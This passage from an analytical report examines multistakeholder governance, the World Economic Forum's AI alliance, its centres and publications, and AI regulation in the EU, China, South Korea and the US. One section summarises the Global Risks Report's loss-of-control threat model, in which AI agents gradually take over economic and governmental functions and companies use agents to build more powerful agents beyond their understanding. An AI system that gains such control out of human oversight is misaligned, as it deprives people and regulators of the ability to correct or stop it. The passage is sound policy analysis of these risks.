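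But the Forum can influence the UN without a vote, since it has a yearly meeting with the UN's leadership, which few peasant unions have. The agreement also has no clause on conflicts of interest, which the signatories wanted across the whole UN system. That was their most useful demand, and the UN could have met it without ending the partnership. The protests continued in 2020, when 148 groups from 28 countries warned that the Forum's involvement would lead to the "corporate hijacking" of a UN food summit, according to Scoop's *148 Groups Worldwide Urge UN to Sever Partnership with WEF* (2020).

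Some critics object to the word "stakeholder". Democracy Without Borders notes that the UN Charter opens with "We the Peoples", not "We the Stakeholders". Calling both a shareholder and a villager stakeholders treats the shareholder's profit and the villager's drinking water as interests to balance, when the villager may have a right that nobody should trade away.

### Capture and unequal resources

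The danger critics mention most is regulatory capture, in which rules come to favour the companies they should restrain. Supporters try to exclude it by definition. Global Partners Digital's *New study published on multistakeholder governance* quotes an international commission's description of a model in which those affected can take part "yet where no single interest can unilaterally capture control". Whether a body achieves that aim depends on its voting rules.

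Many multistakeholder bodies decide by consensus, which prevents any one company from forcing a rule through. It also lets a company that dislikes regulation block new rules, which is all it needs to do if none exist yet. Consensus can therefore stop good rules as well as bad ones. It works better for technical standards, since engineers on all sides usually want their machines to connect and are worse off if agreement is delayed.

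Capture is also common in ordinary government. In 2008, US investigators found that federal officials who managed oil royalties had accepted gifts from oil companies. An open multistakeholder body may even make capture easier to detect. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes its proceedings and most of its mailing lists, so anyone can check what each company's engineers argued for. But Raymond and DeNardis describe heavy capture in global finance, where private firms took over parts of the regulators' job. Openness helps against capture only if the public can read the record and someone outside the body has the authority to act on it.

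Money also gives some participants an advantage over others with the same formal rights. Anyone may join the Task Force, but useful participation takes technical training, good English and the fare to international meetings. A large company can send ten engineers to a meeting, while a small charity may have to choose between attending and paying a month's rent. Poor countries have the same difficulty in treaty talks, though Raymond and DeNardis observe that many of them prefer the older bodies, which give every state an equal vote.

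Voting rules can correct some of this. The Forest Stewardship Council divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with a third of the votes each, and splits every chamber's votes equally between richer and poorer countries. The economic chamber therefore has the same share of the vote whether it includes five timber companies or fifty. These rules stop the better-funded side from winning by having more members, but they don't cover anyone's travel costs.

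Gleckman proposes four ways forward. Governments could keep multinationals out of policymaking, make the UN's economic and social decisions binding, create a new institution that gives companies and civil society a formal place, or agree on a treaty with rules for multistakeholder groups. His model for exclusion is the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which obliges governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests. Exclusion suits a product whose ordinary use kills people, but it suits medicines or software badly because the public wants the product and needs the maker's help to keep it safe. The treaty is the most modest of his proposals and the easiest to defend, although several of the governments that would have to agree on it don't want civil society to take part.

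### A minister, a company and a charity

Suppose a government sets up a panel to write safety rules for new medical software. Its members are the health minister, the company that makes the software, and a patients' charity that gets 40% of its income from that company.

If the state, the company and the charity representing civil society share the decision, the panel is multistakeholder by Raymond and DeNardis's definition, which requires only two classes. The panel would still qualify without the charity, so the label doesn't show whether patients have a voice.

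When a company, a minister and a charity funded by the company make decisions together, their power depends on the voting rule and on whether the charity is independent. Under majority voting with an independent charity, each member casts the deciding vote whenever the other two disagree, so the three have equal power. If the charity always votes with the company, the company wins every vote and the minister's vote has no effect. Under unanimity, the company can block any restriction whatever the charity does. An independent charity could at least block a weak rule, but one that follows the company won't.

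If the minister chose both members, parliament can question that choice. If the company suggested the charity, it has in effect filled two of the three seats. Voters or the prime minister can remove the minister, but the patients the charity claims to speak for probably can't remove its trustees. The rules will bind the company and perhaps the hospitals, while the patients bear the risk if the rules are too weak.

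The charity may be independent even if it takes company money, as some charities criticise their donors. It may also know more about the patients than anyone else. Barring every group with industry funding might leave no patients' group on the panel. The minister may have interests too, if the software company employs 2,000 people in a marginal constituency.

The government can repair most of this without expelling anyone. The charity should publish its funding, and the government should pay for a second patients' group that takes no money from the company and is chosen by patients' organisations. The charity, the new group and the company should all give their evidence in public. The minister should then decide alone and publish the reasons, which can be challenged in court if they are bad. The panel then becomes a consultation, where the company can still explain its product as fully as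 it likes but no longer votes on the rules that will bind it.

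## What the Forum has said and done about AI

The Forum cannot regulate AI, so its influence depends on whether governments and companies use the advice it publishes. It has published a lot, and several governments have tried parts of its advice.

### From one field in ten to the "Intelligent Age"

Schwab's 2015 essay in *Foreign Affairs* listed AI first among ten fields in which breakthroughs were arriving together. The others were robotics, the internet of things, driverless vehicles, 3D printing, nanotechnology, biotechnology, materials science, energy storage and quantum computing. He mentioned some recent progress in AI, but his argument depended little on it.

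Chatbots made AI more important to the Forum. In September 2024 Schwab wrote that the world had entered an "Intelligent Age", and the Forum made "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age" the theme of the Davos meeting in January 2025. The theme for January 2026, the first meeting after Schwab left, was "A Spirit of Dialogue", which does not mention technology. AI still kept its new importance, and in the annual report of September 2026 the staff describe it as the "connective layer" that links other technologies.

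The Forum has therefore gone from listing AI as one technology among several to treating it as the one that connects the others. This fits the evidence better than the 2015 version did, because AI is the only listed technology whose price has fallen at a record rate.

The Forum has given AI its own centre and now uses "Fourth Industrial Revolution" mainly as the name of a network. In June 2024 its AI alliance still belonged to the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, according to the World Economic Forum's *Shaping the future of artificial intelligence* (2024). By September 2026 the alliance belonged to a separate Centre for AI Excellence, which also runs the Technology Convergence Initiative and the platform on regulation that the Forum shares with the Emirati government. In its list of initiatives from that month, the World Economic Forum places the Fourth Industrial Revolution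 Network under a Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation, beside projects on space, quantum computing and robots. The web address of the frontier centre's page still has the old name.

### The network of centres

The network had 23 centres in September 2026. The Forum launched five of them at Davos that January, a year after the World Economic Forum's *Three New Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Announced* (2025) had added Oman, South Africa and Riyadh. Since the network had 22 members in mid-2025, about four others must have dropped out, unless the Forum now counts differently. The new centres are these:

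| Location | Host | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| London | Imperial College London | Use of AI in British industries |
| Paris | VivaTech, an annual technology fair | AI in Europe and European competitiveness |
| Abu Dhabi | Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence | AI research, infrastructure and adoption |
| Abu Dhabi | Technology Innovation Institute | Quantum technology, robotics and space |
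| Andhra Pradesh, India | The state government | Energy and cybersecurity |

Business Report (2026) says the centres will develop policy frameworks, pilot projects and regional initiatives with governments, researchers and industry. Their published missions are mostly about speeding up the use of technology. Most mention responsibility or resilience, but none of the three AI centres lists testing or controlling powerful models as its purpose.

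Each centre has a host that supplies its premises and usually its staff. Most of the hosts listed in the World Economic Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026) are public bodies, such as the finance ministry in Qatar, the economy ministry in Azerbaijan and the People's Committee of Ho Chi Minh City. India's national centre is an exception, as the Forum hosts it itself. In most of these countries the state runs the centre, picks subjects that suit its own development plan and invites companies in. This runs contrary to the fear of some critics that companies are using the Forum to take over government. Saudi Arabia's centre, for instance, works to the kingdom's Vision 2030 plan. The minister gets a recognised brand and foreign contacts, and the ministry still makes the decisions.

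It also makes the centres poor critics of their hosts. A centre inside an economy ministry will probably not publish a report opposing the ministry's plans for AI.

### Who belongs to the AI alliance

The Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance on 15 June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. The World Economic Forum (2023) gave it three priorities: safe systems, sustainable applications, and resilient governance and regulation. Earlier that week the UN secretary-general had backed a proposal by some AI executives for an international watchdog, according to Digital Nation's *World Economic Forum launches AI Governance Alliance*. The alliance was a much lighter arrangement, whose members would write recommendations but carry out no inspections.

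The Forum had made an earlier attempt in January 2021, when it started a Global AI Action Alliance with more than 100 organisations and $500,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity. According to VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches global alliance to speed adoption of trustworthy AI*, the steering committee included IBM's chief executive, the OECD, UNESCO and Sharan Burrow, the head of the International Trade Union Confederation.

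The present steering committee has 15 members, whom the World Economic Forum's *Our Partners* lists by name:

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies (10) | Google (two people), Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, IBM, Qualcomm, Salesforce, the consultancy Bain, and Andrew Ng's firm DeepLearning.AI |
| Governments (3) | Ministers from Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates |
| Universities (2) | Oxford and Tsinghua |

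The committee has no trade union, campaign group or consumer body, although the Forum describes the whole alliance as including civil society. It advises on and reviews the alliance's publications. Companies hold a majority on the committee, which is less serious than it would be on a regulator because the committee makes no rules. But some of the world's largest AI developers still review the advice that governments receive about AI.

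Small countries have their own reasons for taking part. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister and a member of the committee, said Rwanda had joined so that it and its region would not have to "play catch up". Few other bodies include both a Rwandan minister and senior people from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The alliance's membership has grown quickly, though the Forum's figures differ. In June 2024 it had more than 350 members from over 280 organisations. The World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* now gives 603 members from more than 500 organisations, while its *AI Global Alliance* page gives more than 1,200 individuals and 600 organisations.

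Consulting firms, which the Forum calls "knowledge partners", help write most of the reports. IBM Consulting and Accenture worked on the first three papers in January 2024. The Forum's *Our Reports* has 19 entries, of which 13 credit a consulting firm, including six that credit Accenture. These firms know how large organisations use AI and can provide staff that the Forum lacks. They also earn money by helping organisations adopt AI, so it would be awkward for them to recommend waiting.

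Sometime between September 2025 and September 2026, the Forum renamed its AI Governance Alliance the AI Global Alliance, keeping the initials AIGA. A playbook published in September 2025 used the old name, and the Forum's annual report used the new one in September 2026. The Forum also applies the new name to earlier events, so the alliance's own timeline now begins with the "Launch of the AI Global Alliance" in June 2023.

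The loss of the word "governance" fits what the alliance now does. Two of its three original priorities were safety and regulation. Only two of its seven current workstreams, on frontier AI and on governance, deal mainly with those subjects. The others cover the use of AI in industry, companies built around AI, prizes for successful applications, energy, and the competitiveness of countries and regions.

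### What the publications recommend

The San Francisco centre wrote most of the Forum's early AI publications with governments, and the alliance produced the later ones.

| Publication | Main audience | Central advice |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on buying AI, 2019–2020 | Government departments | Examine data, risks and future maintenance before signing a contract |
| Facial recognition frameworks, 2020–2022 | Airports, stations and police | Adopt principles, then check practice against a questionnaire |
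| Presidio recommendations, 2023 | Developers and governments | Test models, release them carefully and cooperate across borders |
| "360°" report, 2024 | Governments | Use existing law, fill its gaps and prepare for change |
| Responsible AI playbook, 2025 | Companies and governments | Turn principles into nine practical "plays" |
| Reports on AI agents, 2025 and 2026 | Organisations that use agents | Match an agent's permissions to its risks |
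| Report on security partnerships, 2026 | Governments and technology firms | Replace occasional consultation with standing cooperation |

The facial recognition work began in France, where the Forum's partners included an airport operator and the national railway. It covered what the industry calls flow management, such as letting passengers board by showing their face instead of a ticket. A second framework, in 2021, covered police investigations, in which an officer compares a picture of an unknown person with a database. The Forum wrote it with Interpol, the UN's crime research institute and the Dutch police. Its principles include using the technology only when necessary and proportionate, and having trained people examine any match the software suggests. Police forces can use its questionnaire to check their own practice.

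This is sensible advice for a police force that has already decided to use the technology. But many campaigners in Europe wanted some uses banned, and a framework for responsible use applies only once the question of a ban is settled.

The Presidio recommendations are named after the former army base in San Francisco where the Forum had its centre. The Forum held a meeting on generative AI there in April 2023 and published the 30 recommendations in June. It asked developers to use "red teams", people who try to make a model misbehave, and to tell users when they are dealing with a machine. It asked governments to acquire their own expertise and to cooperate on standards. In January 2024 the alliance added a framework for sharing responsibility among the company that builds a model, the one that adapts it and the one that puts it into a product. The recommendations were good practice for their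 time, but they carry no deadlines or penalties, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company was following them.

The 360° report, which the alliance wrote with Accenture, sets out three tasks for policymakers. First, they should assess how far existing law covers generative AI and where it falls short. For example, a fraudster who clones someone's voice already breaks fraud law, but it may be unclear whether the company that supplied the voice software is liable to the victim. Second, they should divide responsibilities among government, industry, civil society and universities. Finally, they should prepare for the future by building expertise, watching for new risks and working with other countries. A government could do nearly all of this through its ordinary ministries.

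The September 2025 playbook, also produced with Accenture, is aimed more at managers. Its nine plays are mostly uncontroversial and include putting someone in charge of AI governance, managing risks according to where a system is used, and teaching employees about responsible AI.

Capgemini helped write the reports on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The November 2025 report classifies agents by their role, autonomy, predictability and the setting in which they work, and recommends stronger safeguards as the risk rises. For example, an agent that can pay suppliers needs much more supervision than one that sorts a company's incoming mail. The sequel, in May 2026, introduced the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a record of what an agent can do and what its owner allows it to do. The report calls for profiles that an organisation can enforce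 and audit. Such a profile is more useful than a general principle because it can show the owner where an agent's abilities exceed its permissions. If an agent can delete a customer database but is only allowed to read it, the owner can remove its ability to delete.

### How to buy AI, step by step

The procurement guidelines show best what the Forum's approach looks like in practice. Britain's Office for Artificial Intelligence sent an official to work on them at the San Francisco centre, released a draft in September 2019 and published the final text in June 2020. The text is organised around ten considerations. Suppose a roads agency wants software to predict which bridges will need repair. It would proceed roughly as follows:

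1. **Fit the purchase into a strategy.** The agency finds out what the government plans to do with AI and whether another department already has a suitable system.
2. **Assemble a mixed team.** Bridge engineers, data specialists, lawyers and buyers work together from the start, along with the inspectors who will use the software.
3. **Examine the data before inviting bids.** If the agency has good records only for motorway bridges, predictions about village bridges will be unreliable.
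4. **Weigh benefits and risks.** The main danger here is that inspectors stop visiting a bridge that the software wrongly calls safe.
5. **Talk to suppliers early.** The agency learns what is possible and lets small firms hear about the project.
6. **Describe the problem and leave the solution open.** The tender asks for a way to find weak bridges and doesn't specify a type of AI. A simpler statistical method might win.
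7. **Plan who is accountable.** Someone has to answer for the system's decisions and for the security of its data.
8. **Avoid black boxes and lock-in.** The supplier must be able to explain the predictions, and the agency must be able to change supplier without losing its records.
9. **Test the bids for technical and ethical limits.** Evaluators ask each bidder where its system fails, and score the answer.
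10. **Plan for the system's whole life.** The contract covers training, monitoring, updates and eventual retirement.

The method uses a power that every government already has, so the agency needs no new law. A supplier who wants the money must sign a contract that includes the terms, which makes otherwise voluntary advice enforceable.

It applies only to what governments buy, so it does not cover a chatbot that millions of people use at home. The eighth step has also become harder to follow since 2020, because even the developers of large language models cannot fully explain the models' output, and a small agency is unlikely to persuade a company like Microsoft or Google to change its terms.

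### What governments did with the advice

Britain adopted the guidelines as official guidance, though departments could ignore them. In autumn 2023 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, surveyed 87 government bodies and found that only about a fifth had a strategy for AI, which the guidelines had called for as a first step three years earlier. This suggests that few officials had organised their work around the guidelines, though it does not prove that the guidelines failed, as some of those bodies may have had no AI to buy.

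The Forum turned the guidelines into *AI Procurement in a Box*, a kit for other countries. In São Paulo, the metro company and a large teaching hospital tried it, and the Forum published an account of their experience in 2022. Public bodies in the Gulf also took part in trials.

In January 2020, Singapore's regulators released a guide, written with the Forum's centre and about 60 organisations, that companies can use to assess their own handling of AI. Police forces in countries including Brazil, France, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Sweden tested the facial recognition framework, which was revised in November 2022. In Rwanda, the local centre helped its host ministry write a national AI policy, which the cabinet approved in 2023.

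The most ambitious trial was in farming. India's centre developed a programme called AI for Agriculture Innovation, and from 2022 the state of Telangana tried it with about 7,000 chilli farmers, who received advice by phone, AI-based quality tests and access to a digital marketplace. The organisers reported that yields rose by 21% and that farmers got 8% more for each unit they sold, which together imply an increase in revenue of about 31%. The state decided to extend the scheme to hundreds of thousands of farmers. Chilli prices vary widely from year to year, so some or all of the 8% may have had nothing to do with AI, but the yield gain is large even without it.

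Nearly all these examples predate the alliance. The 2026 report on the network contains 13 case studies from September 2024 to December 2025, and none describes a government adopting one of the alliance's governance frameworks. Several are about skills and several about industrial policy. Only the Indian agriculture programme is mainly about AI.

The most solid result is a Serbian law unrelated to AI. Employees on long-term sick leave used to carry paper forms between their doctor, employer and health insurer. The centre in Belgrade coordinated a reform that put this exchange online, preparing the law, regulations and software at the same time. It consulted more than 500 people on the law, changed the text in response and held information days for another 3,000. Employers save an estimated $7.5 million to $18 million a year on more than 150,000 cases. That is about $50 to $120 a case, which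 is believable for a process that used to need several trips and signatures.

The training programmes have weaker results than their headline numbers suggest:

| Programme | Reported result | A closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan: free online courses from Coursera | 52,500 people enrolled | They completed 86,000 of the 243,000 courses they started, about 35% |
| Medellín: free places on Google courses | 2,138 people trained | Google had offered 10,000 places, so about a fifth led to training |
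| Telangana: laboratory skills for graduates | 105 job and internship offers | The programme took 140 students out of 1,500 applicants |

Most people abandon online courses, so a completion rate of 35% is respectable. In Medellín, the centre plans to open 20,000 more places on Google courses, although most of the first 10,000 do not appear to have led to anyone being trained. The Telangana scheme was small but seems to have worked well. The state paid 85% of the cost, 83% of the students were women, and nearly half were the first graduates in their families. However, the scheme's organisers could choose the best of many applicants, and some of those chosen would have found jobs anyway.

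Saudi Arabia was the first country to pilot the Forum's blueprint for a quantum economy. Its centre set up a steering committee, held workshops and published a national framework, *Towards Saudi Arabia's Quantum-Enabled Future*. The network report presents the framework as the pilot's result. A published plan may well help ministries to coordinate, but it is an odd measure of success for a pilot, which is meant to test whether a plan works.

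Rwanda's centre produced something similar on a larger scale. Ingabire had announced a summit on AI in Africa for late 2024, but it took place in Kigali in April 2025, with more than 2,000 delegates. It ended with the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which sets out shared aims for the design, use and governance of AI but is not binding on governments.

### How the Forum ranks the risks of AI

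The Forum also surveys leaders and experts about global risks. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, released on 14 January 2026, more than 1,300 of them estimated how severe each of 33 risks would be over two years and over ten.

"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the biggest rise of any risk. Only the three leading environmental risks and one other ranked above it over ten years. In its chapter on the survey, the World Economic Forum reports that 4% of respondents chose AI as the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, which put it eighth.

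The Forum's press release announced that "AI anxiety soars". AI does rank much higher when respondents look further ahead, but its rankings barely changed from the 2025 survey, which put it 31st over two years and sixth over ten. For two years running, the Forum's experts have thought that AI is a serious danger but not an immediate one. The Forum's 2015 survey of technology executives was a poor guide to timing, and people who expect trouble in ten years have little reason to act soon.

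The report's chapter on AI is much more alarming than most of the alliance's work. Its first concern is jobs. It describes a future in which productivity and unemployment rise together, the gains go mainly to the owners of capital, and a "white-collar rust belt" appears in cities that depend on office work. Another concern is that people may lose their sense of purpose even if governments pay them a basic income. The chapter also warns that military AI could turn a misread missile test into a war before any leader had time to intervene.

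The authors then call a loss of control to AI systems the "ultimate threat to societies". As agents, robots and automated systems take over one function after another, people may gradually lose influence over the economy and government without ever deciding to give it up. The authors do not think this requires a sudden leap in AI's ability. They add that the more companies use AI agents to develop the next agents, the greater the risk that the companies will no longer understand how their systems work. Developing agents this way would also speed up progress, which leaves regulators less time.

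After this, the recommendations are surprisingly mild. The chapter ends with three paragraphs of "Actions for today". The first is about retraining workers, creating jobs and tracking the labour market. The second is about providing public digital infrastructure, education and support for people who lose their jobs to technology. Only the third deals with AI safety. In it, the World Economic Forum calls for countries to coordinate on minimum standards of safety and transparency, which would need cooperation like that on nuclear or biological weapons. The Forum doesn't say who would write the standards, who would inspect laboratories or what would happen to a company that refused.

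The mismatch arises because the Forum has more than ten years of experience with skills and employment, through its *Future of Jobs* surveys and its centres' training schemes. Its members can also act on its advice in that area without waiting for anyone. Controlling advanced AI requires someone with the power to stop a company, which neither the Forum nor its partners can provide. A reader who looked only at the actions would conclude that the main response to AI should be learning to use it.

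### Loss of control and concentrated power

The alliance's own papers have the same emphasis. Of the seven reports it published in the first half of 2026, only the May report on agents is about keeping AI under control. The other six deal with applying AI in companies, redesigning businesses around it, investing in it, building national infrastructure for it and making the most of it in Asia.

The agent reports are the Forum's most useful work on control, and following them would prevent many ordinary accidents. But they are written for organisations that deploy agents. A bank can limit what an agent does with customers' accounts, but it can't control how OpenAI or Google trained the underlying model, and it probably couldn't detect a fault that the developer had missed. A bank's permission system also does nothing about the danger the *Global Risks Report* describes, of developers using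 agents inside their own laboratories to build more powerful ones.

The alliance has a workstream on frontier AI for that part of the problem. It brings together chief science officers and AI producers to develop "technical guardrails". Any serious effort would need them because they understand the models best, but under this arrangement nobody outside the industry can reject a guardrail as too weak.

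The Forum now pays more attention to the concentration of power in a few companies. Its 2024 risk report examined market concentration in AI. Two of the alliance's 2026 reports, both written with Bain, are about sovereignty, meaning how far a country controls the AI it relies on. They advise governments to balance domestic ownership with trusted foreign partners and to invest where they have an advantage. This advice treats concentration as a problem between countries, which it is, but a country that succeeded could still end up depending on one or two powerful companies of its own.

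In September 2026 the Forum addressed the companies' power directly, in a report on partnerships between governments and the private sector in security. It observes that a handful of firms develop and control the leading models, the cloud services, the computing capacity and the data they need, and that governments often try to control technologies of which they "are not the custodians". According to the Times of Oman's *Geopolitical conflicts, AI reshape global security; need 'institutionalised' public-private cooperation* (2026), the report tells governments to make companies a permanent part of security planning, where they now tend to consult them only in a crisis. The two sides should:

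- define who does what and who is accountable;
- build trust through small projects before large ones;
- set up channels for sharing information and for talking in a crisis;
- plan jointly and agree on common standards;
- try out new forms of cooperation in coalitions of trusted partners.

For example, a government worried about AI-assisted attacks on its power grid might start by exchanging warnings with one AI developer and one electricity company. If that went well, they could rehearse an attack together and then agree on who would shut down what. According to the report, companies would risk their secrets and their reputation in other markets, and closer ties could create new dependencies.

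The paper illustrates the companies' importance with an episode in which American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models, which it later restored. Open Magazine's *AI and Geopolitical Conflicts Are Rewriting Global Security Rules, Warns WEF* (2026) reports the same example. The episode also shows that one government could use ordinary legal powers to make a leading developer withdraw its best models. Other governments had no control over the decision, though their citizens and companies lost access.

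Permanent partnerships would help governments live with their dependence on a few developers but would not reduce it. A government that wanted to reduce it would look to competition law, public computing capacity or revocable licences. An alliance whose steering committee includes Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI is unlikely to propose those measures.

Some of the Forum's contributors are more willing to say that companies need binding rules. In June 2025 the World Economic Forum (2025) published an article on frontier technology that repeats Schwab's view that governments cannot govern it alone and must update their rules as often as software. But the article also says that voluntary codes and advisory boards "cannot replace global rules", or at least standards agreed between countries.

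## State-led AI regulation compared with the Forum's approach

The Forum can advise a developer to test its models, but it cannot force the developer to do so. A government can if it has the power to make binding rules, inspect companies and punish breaches. Binding rules apply to a company whether or not it agreed to them. Inspectors can demand documents, question staff or test products, so the government does not have to depend on companies to report their own breaches. Punishment can be a fine, an order to withdraw the product or the loss of a licence, and without it inspectors could only ask companies to comply. Regulation is fully state-led when a public authority holds all three powers.

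Governments also issue many rules that carry none of these powers. In August 2026 South Korea announced national AI ethics principles based on human dignity, the common good and sustainability, with seven guidelines. Experts regarded them as closer to a declaration of values than to enforceable rules, according to *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026). Such principles resemble a Forum white paper more than a statute.

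### The EU's AI Act

The EU has gone furthest in giving public authorities all three powers over AI. Its AI Act sorts systems by the harm that their use could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels:

| Risk level | Examples | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school, building face databases by mass scraping | Ban |
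| High | Sorting job applications, scoring exams, credit decisions, safety parts of surgical robots | Safeguards and checks before sale |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that AI is involved |
| Minimal or none | Spam filters, most video games | No new duties |

The EU's AI Act regulates AI more by its use than by its technology. It imposes no special duties on a face recognition program that sorts someone's holiday photographs, but it bans police from using one to identify people in a live crowd, with narrow exceptions. The Act has nine bans. The newest, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse.

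Before a company sells a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, the Act will require the company to identify how the software could harm applicants and reduce those risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging, and design the software so that a person can overrule it. The company will then assess its own compliance, sign a declaration and register the software in an EU database. An employer who buys the software must assign trained people to oversee it and tell applicants that it is in use. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the software's role in the decision.

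General-purpose models have no single use, so the Act treats them separately. Every developer must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers have lighter duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, and the Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, then reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the systemic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

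The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on models since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order corrections and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). In July the Commission adopted procedural rules for these evaluations, which cover testing a model through the same connection that customers' software uses (Sorainen, 2026, *European Legal Update*).

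Fines for model developers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines for banned practices can reach 7% of turnover or €35 million. National authorities enforce the rules on most other AI systems.

The law has taken a long time to arrive. The dates below follow European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its staff updated in October 2026:

| Date | Step |
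|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments agree on a text that now includes general-purpose models |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | First eight bans start |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models start |
| August 2026 | Fines for model developers and most transparency duties start |
| December 2026 | Ninth ban starts, and older generative systems must mark their output |
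| December 2027 | Rules start for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Rules start for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The last of the rules will apply more than seven years after the proposal. The EU postponed the two high-risk dates through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to standards bodies, which had not finished the technical standards that companies need, and to member states, which were slow to set up their authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for supervision.

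Besides postponing duties, the Omnibus added the ninth ban, eased duties on smaller companies and gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems whose maker also built the underlying model. It also softened the duty to make sure that staff understand AI, which lawmakers had found too burdensome for small firms. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only bought time. She is right that the postponed duties remain largely the same. Supporters of those duties object instead to the delay, because people denied loans by faulty programs must wait another 16 months for protection.

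### China's rules for filing and labelling

China has no single national AI law. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has worked with other ministries to regulate one technology at a time, beginning with recommendation algorithms in 2022.

The measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public but not to research or a company's internal use. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. Although officially a filing, the process works much like a licence, since a company cannot lawfully open such a service to the public without it. More than 600 services had completed the filing by late 2025. Under the accompanying technical standard, providers should test their model with at least 2,000 questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions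 it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

A labelling rule followed in September 2025, requiring companies to put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and a hidden one in the file's data. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and flag content that seems AI-generated even if it has none. The EU's comparable duties started eleven months later.

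Chinese officials wrote the generative AI rules quickly, publishing a draft in April 2023 and the final version in July. The rules took effect in August. The draft required output to be true and accurate. Companies objected that no developer could meet this requirement, and the final version asked for effective steps to improve accuracy instead.

China's filing tests are among the strictest in the world, but they reflect the state's priorities. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and much of the testing concerns political content. A state can therefore use binding rules, inspections and penalties for censorship as easily as for safety.

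Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive basic law on AI. The plan also includes legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, as well as safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Earlier in the year, the justice minister had also promised faster work on AI legislation.

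China's government also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers running restricted models abroad but not foreign customers' use of them through a website or app, and it exempts technology that is already public. One stated aim is to prevent misuse, though such controls also protect domestic industry.

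### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The law combines regulation with support for industry. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label its output. Providers of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, must manage the risks, be able to explain the results and keep a person in charge. Additional safety duties apply to the most powerful models, which are those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet other criteria. Large foreign companies must have a representative in the country.

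South Korea's science ministry can investigate and order corrections, but the largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services sees the law as a model for other countries because it puts guidance before punishment in its first year. The company sells AI services in South Korea, so it has an interest in lenient enforcement. But leniency is also sensible because companies and officials are still learning what the law means.

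Much of that is still unclear. Six months after the Act took effect, Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that companies were still worried about how to tell whether a product counts as high-impact. Amendments that took effect in July mostly addressed other matters, telling public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and adding help for people who have difficulty using AI. *South Korea Passes World’s First AI Laws* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes the Act as a bold first step that could also stifle development. If it does, the cause will probably be uncertainty and paperwork, because a $20,000 fine hardly matters to a company that can afford to train a large model.

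### The United States

Congress has passed no general AI law, so the main American rules come from the states. California's law on the most powerful models took effect in January 2026. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish information about it before release and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. It does not create an inspectorate to test the models, so California relies heavily on what companies disclose.

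A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, but later postponed its start date.

The federal government has tried to restrain state regulation of AI. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In November 2026 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

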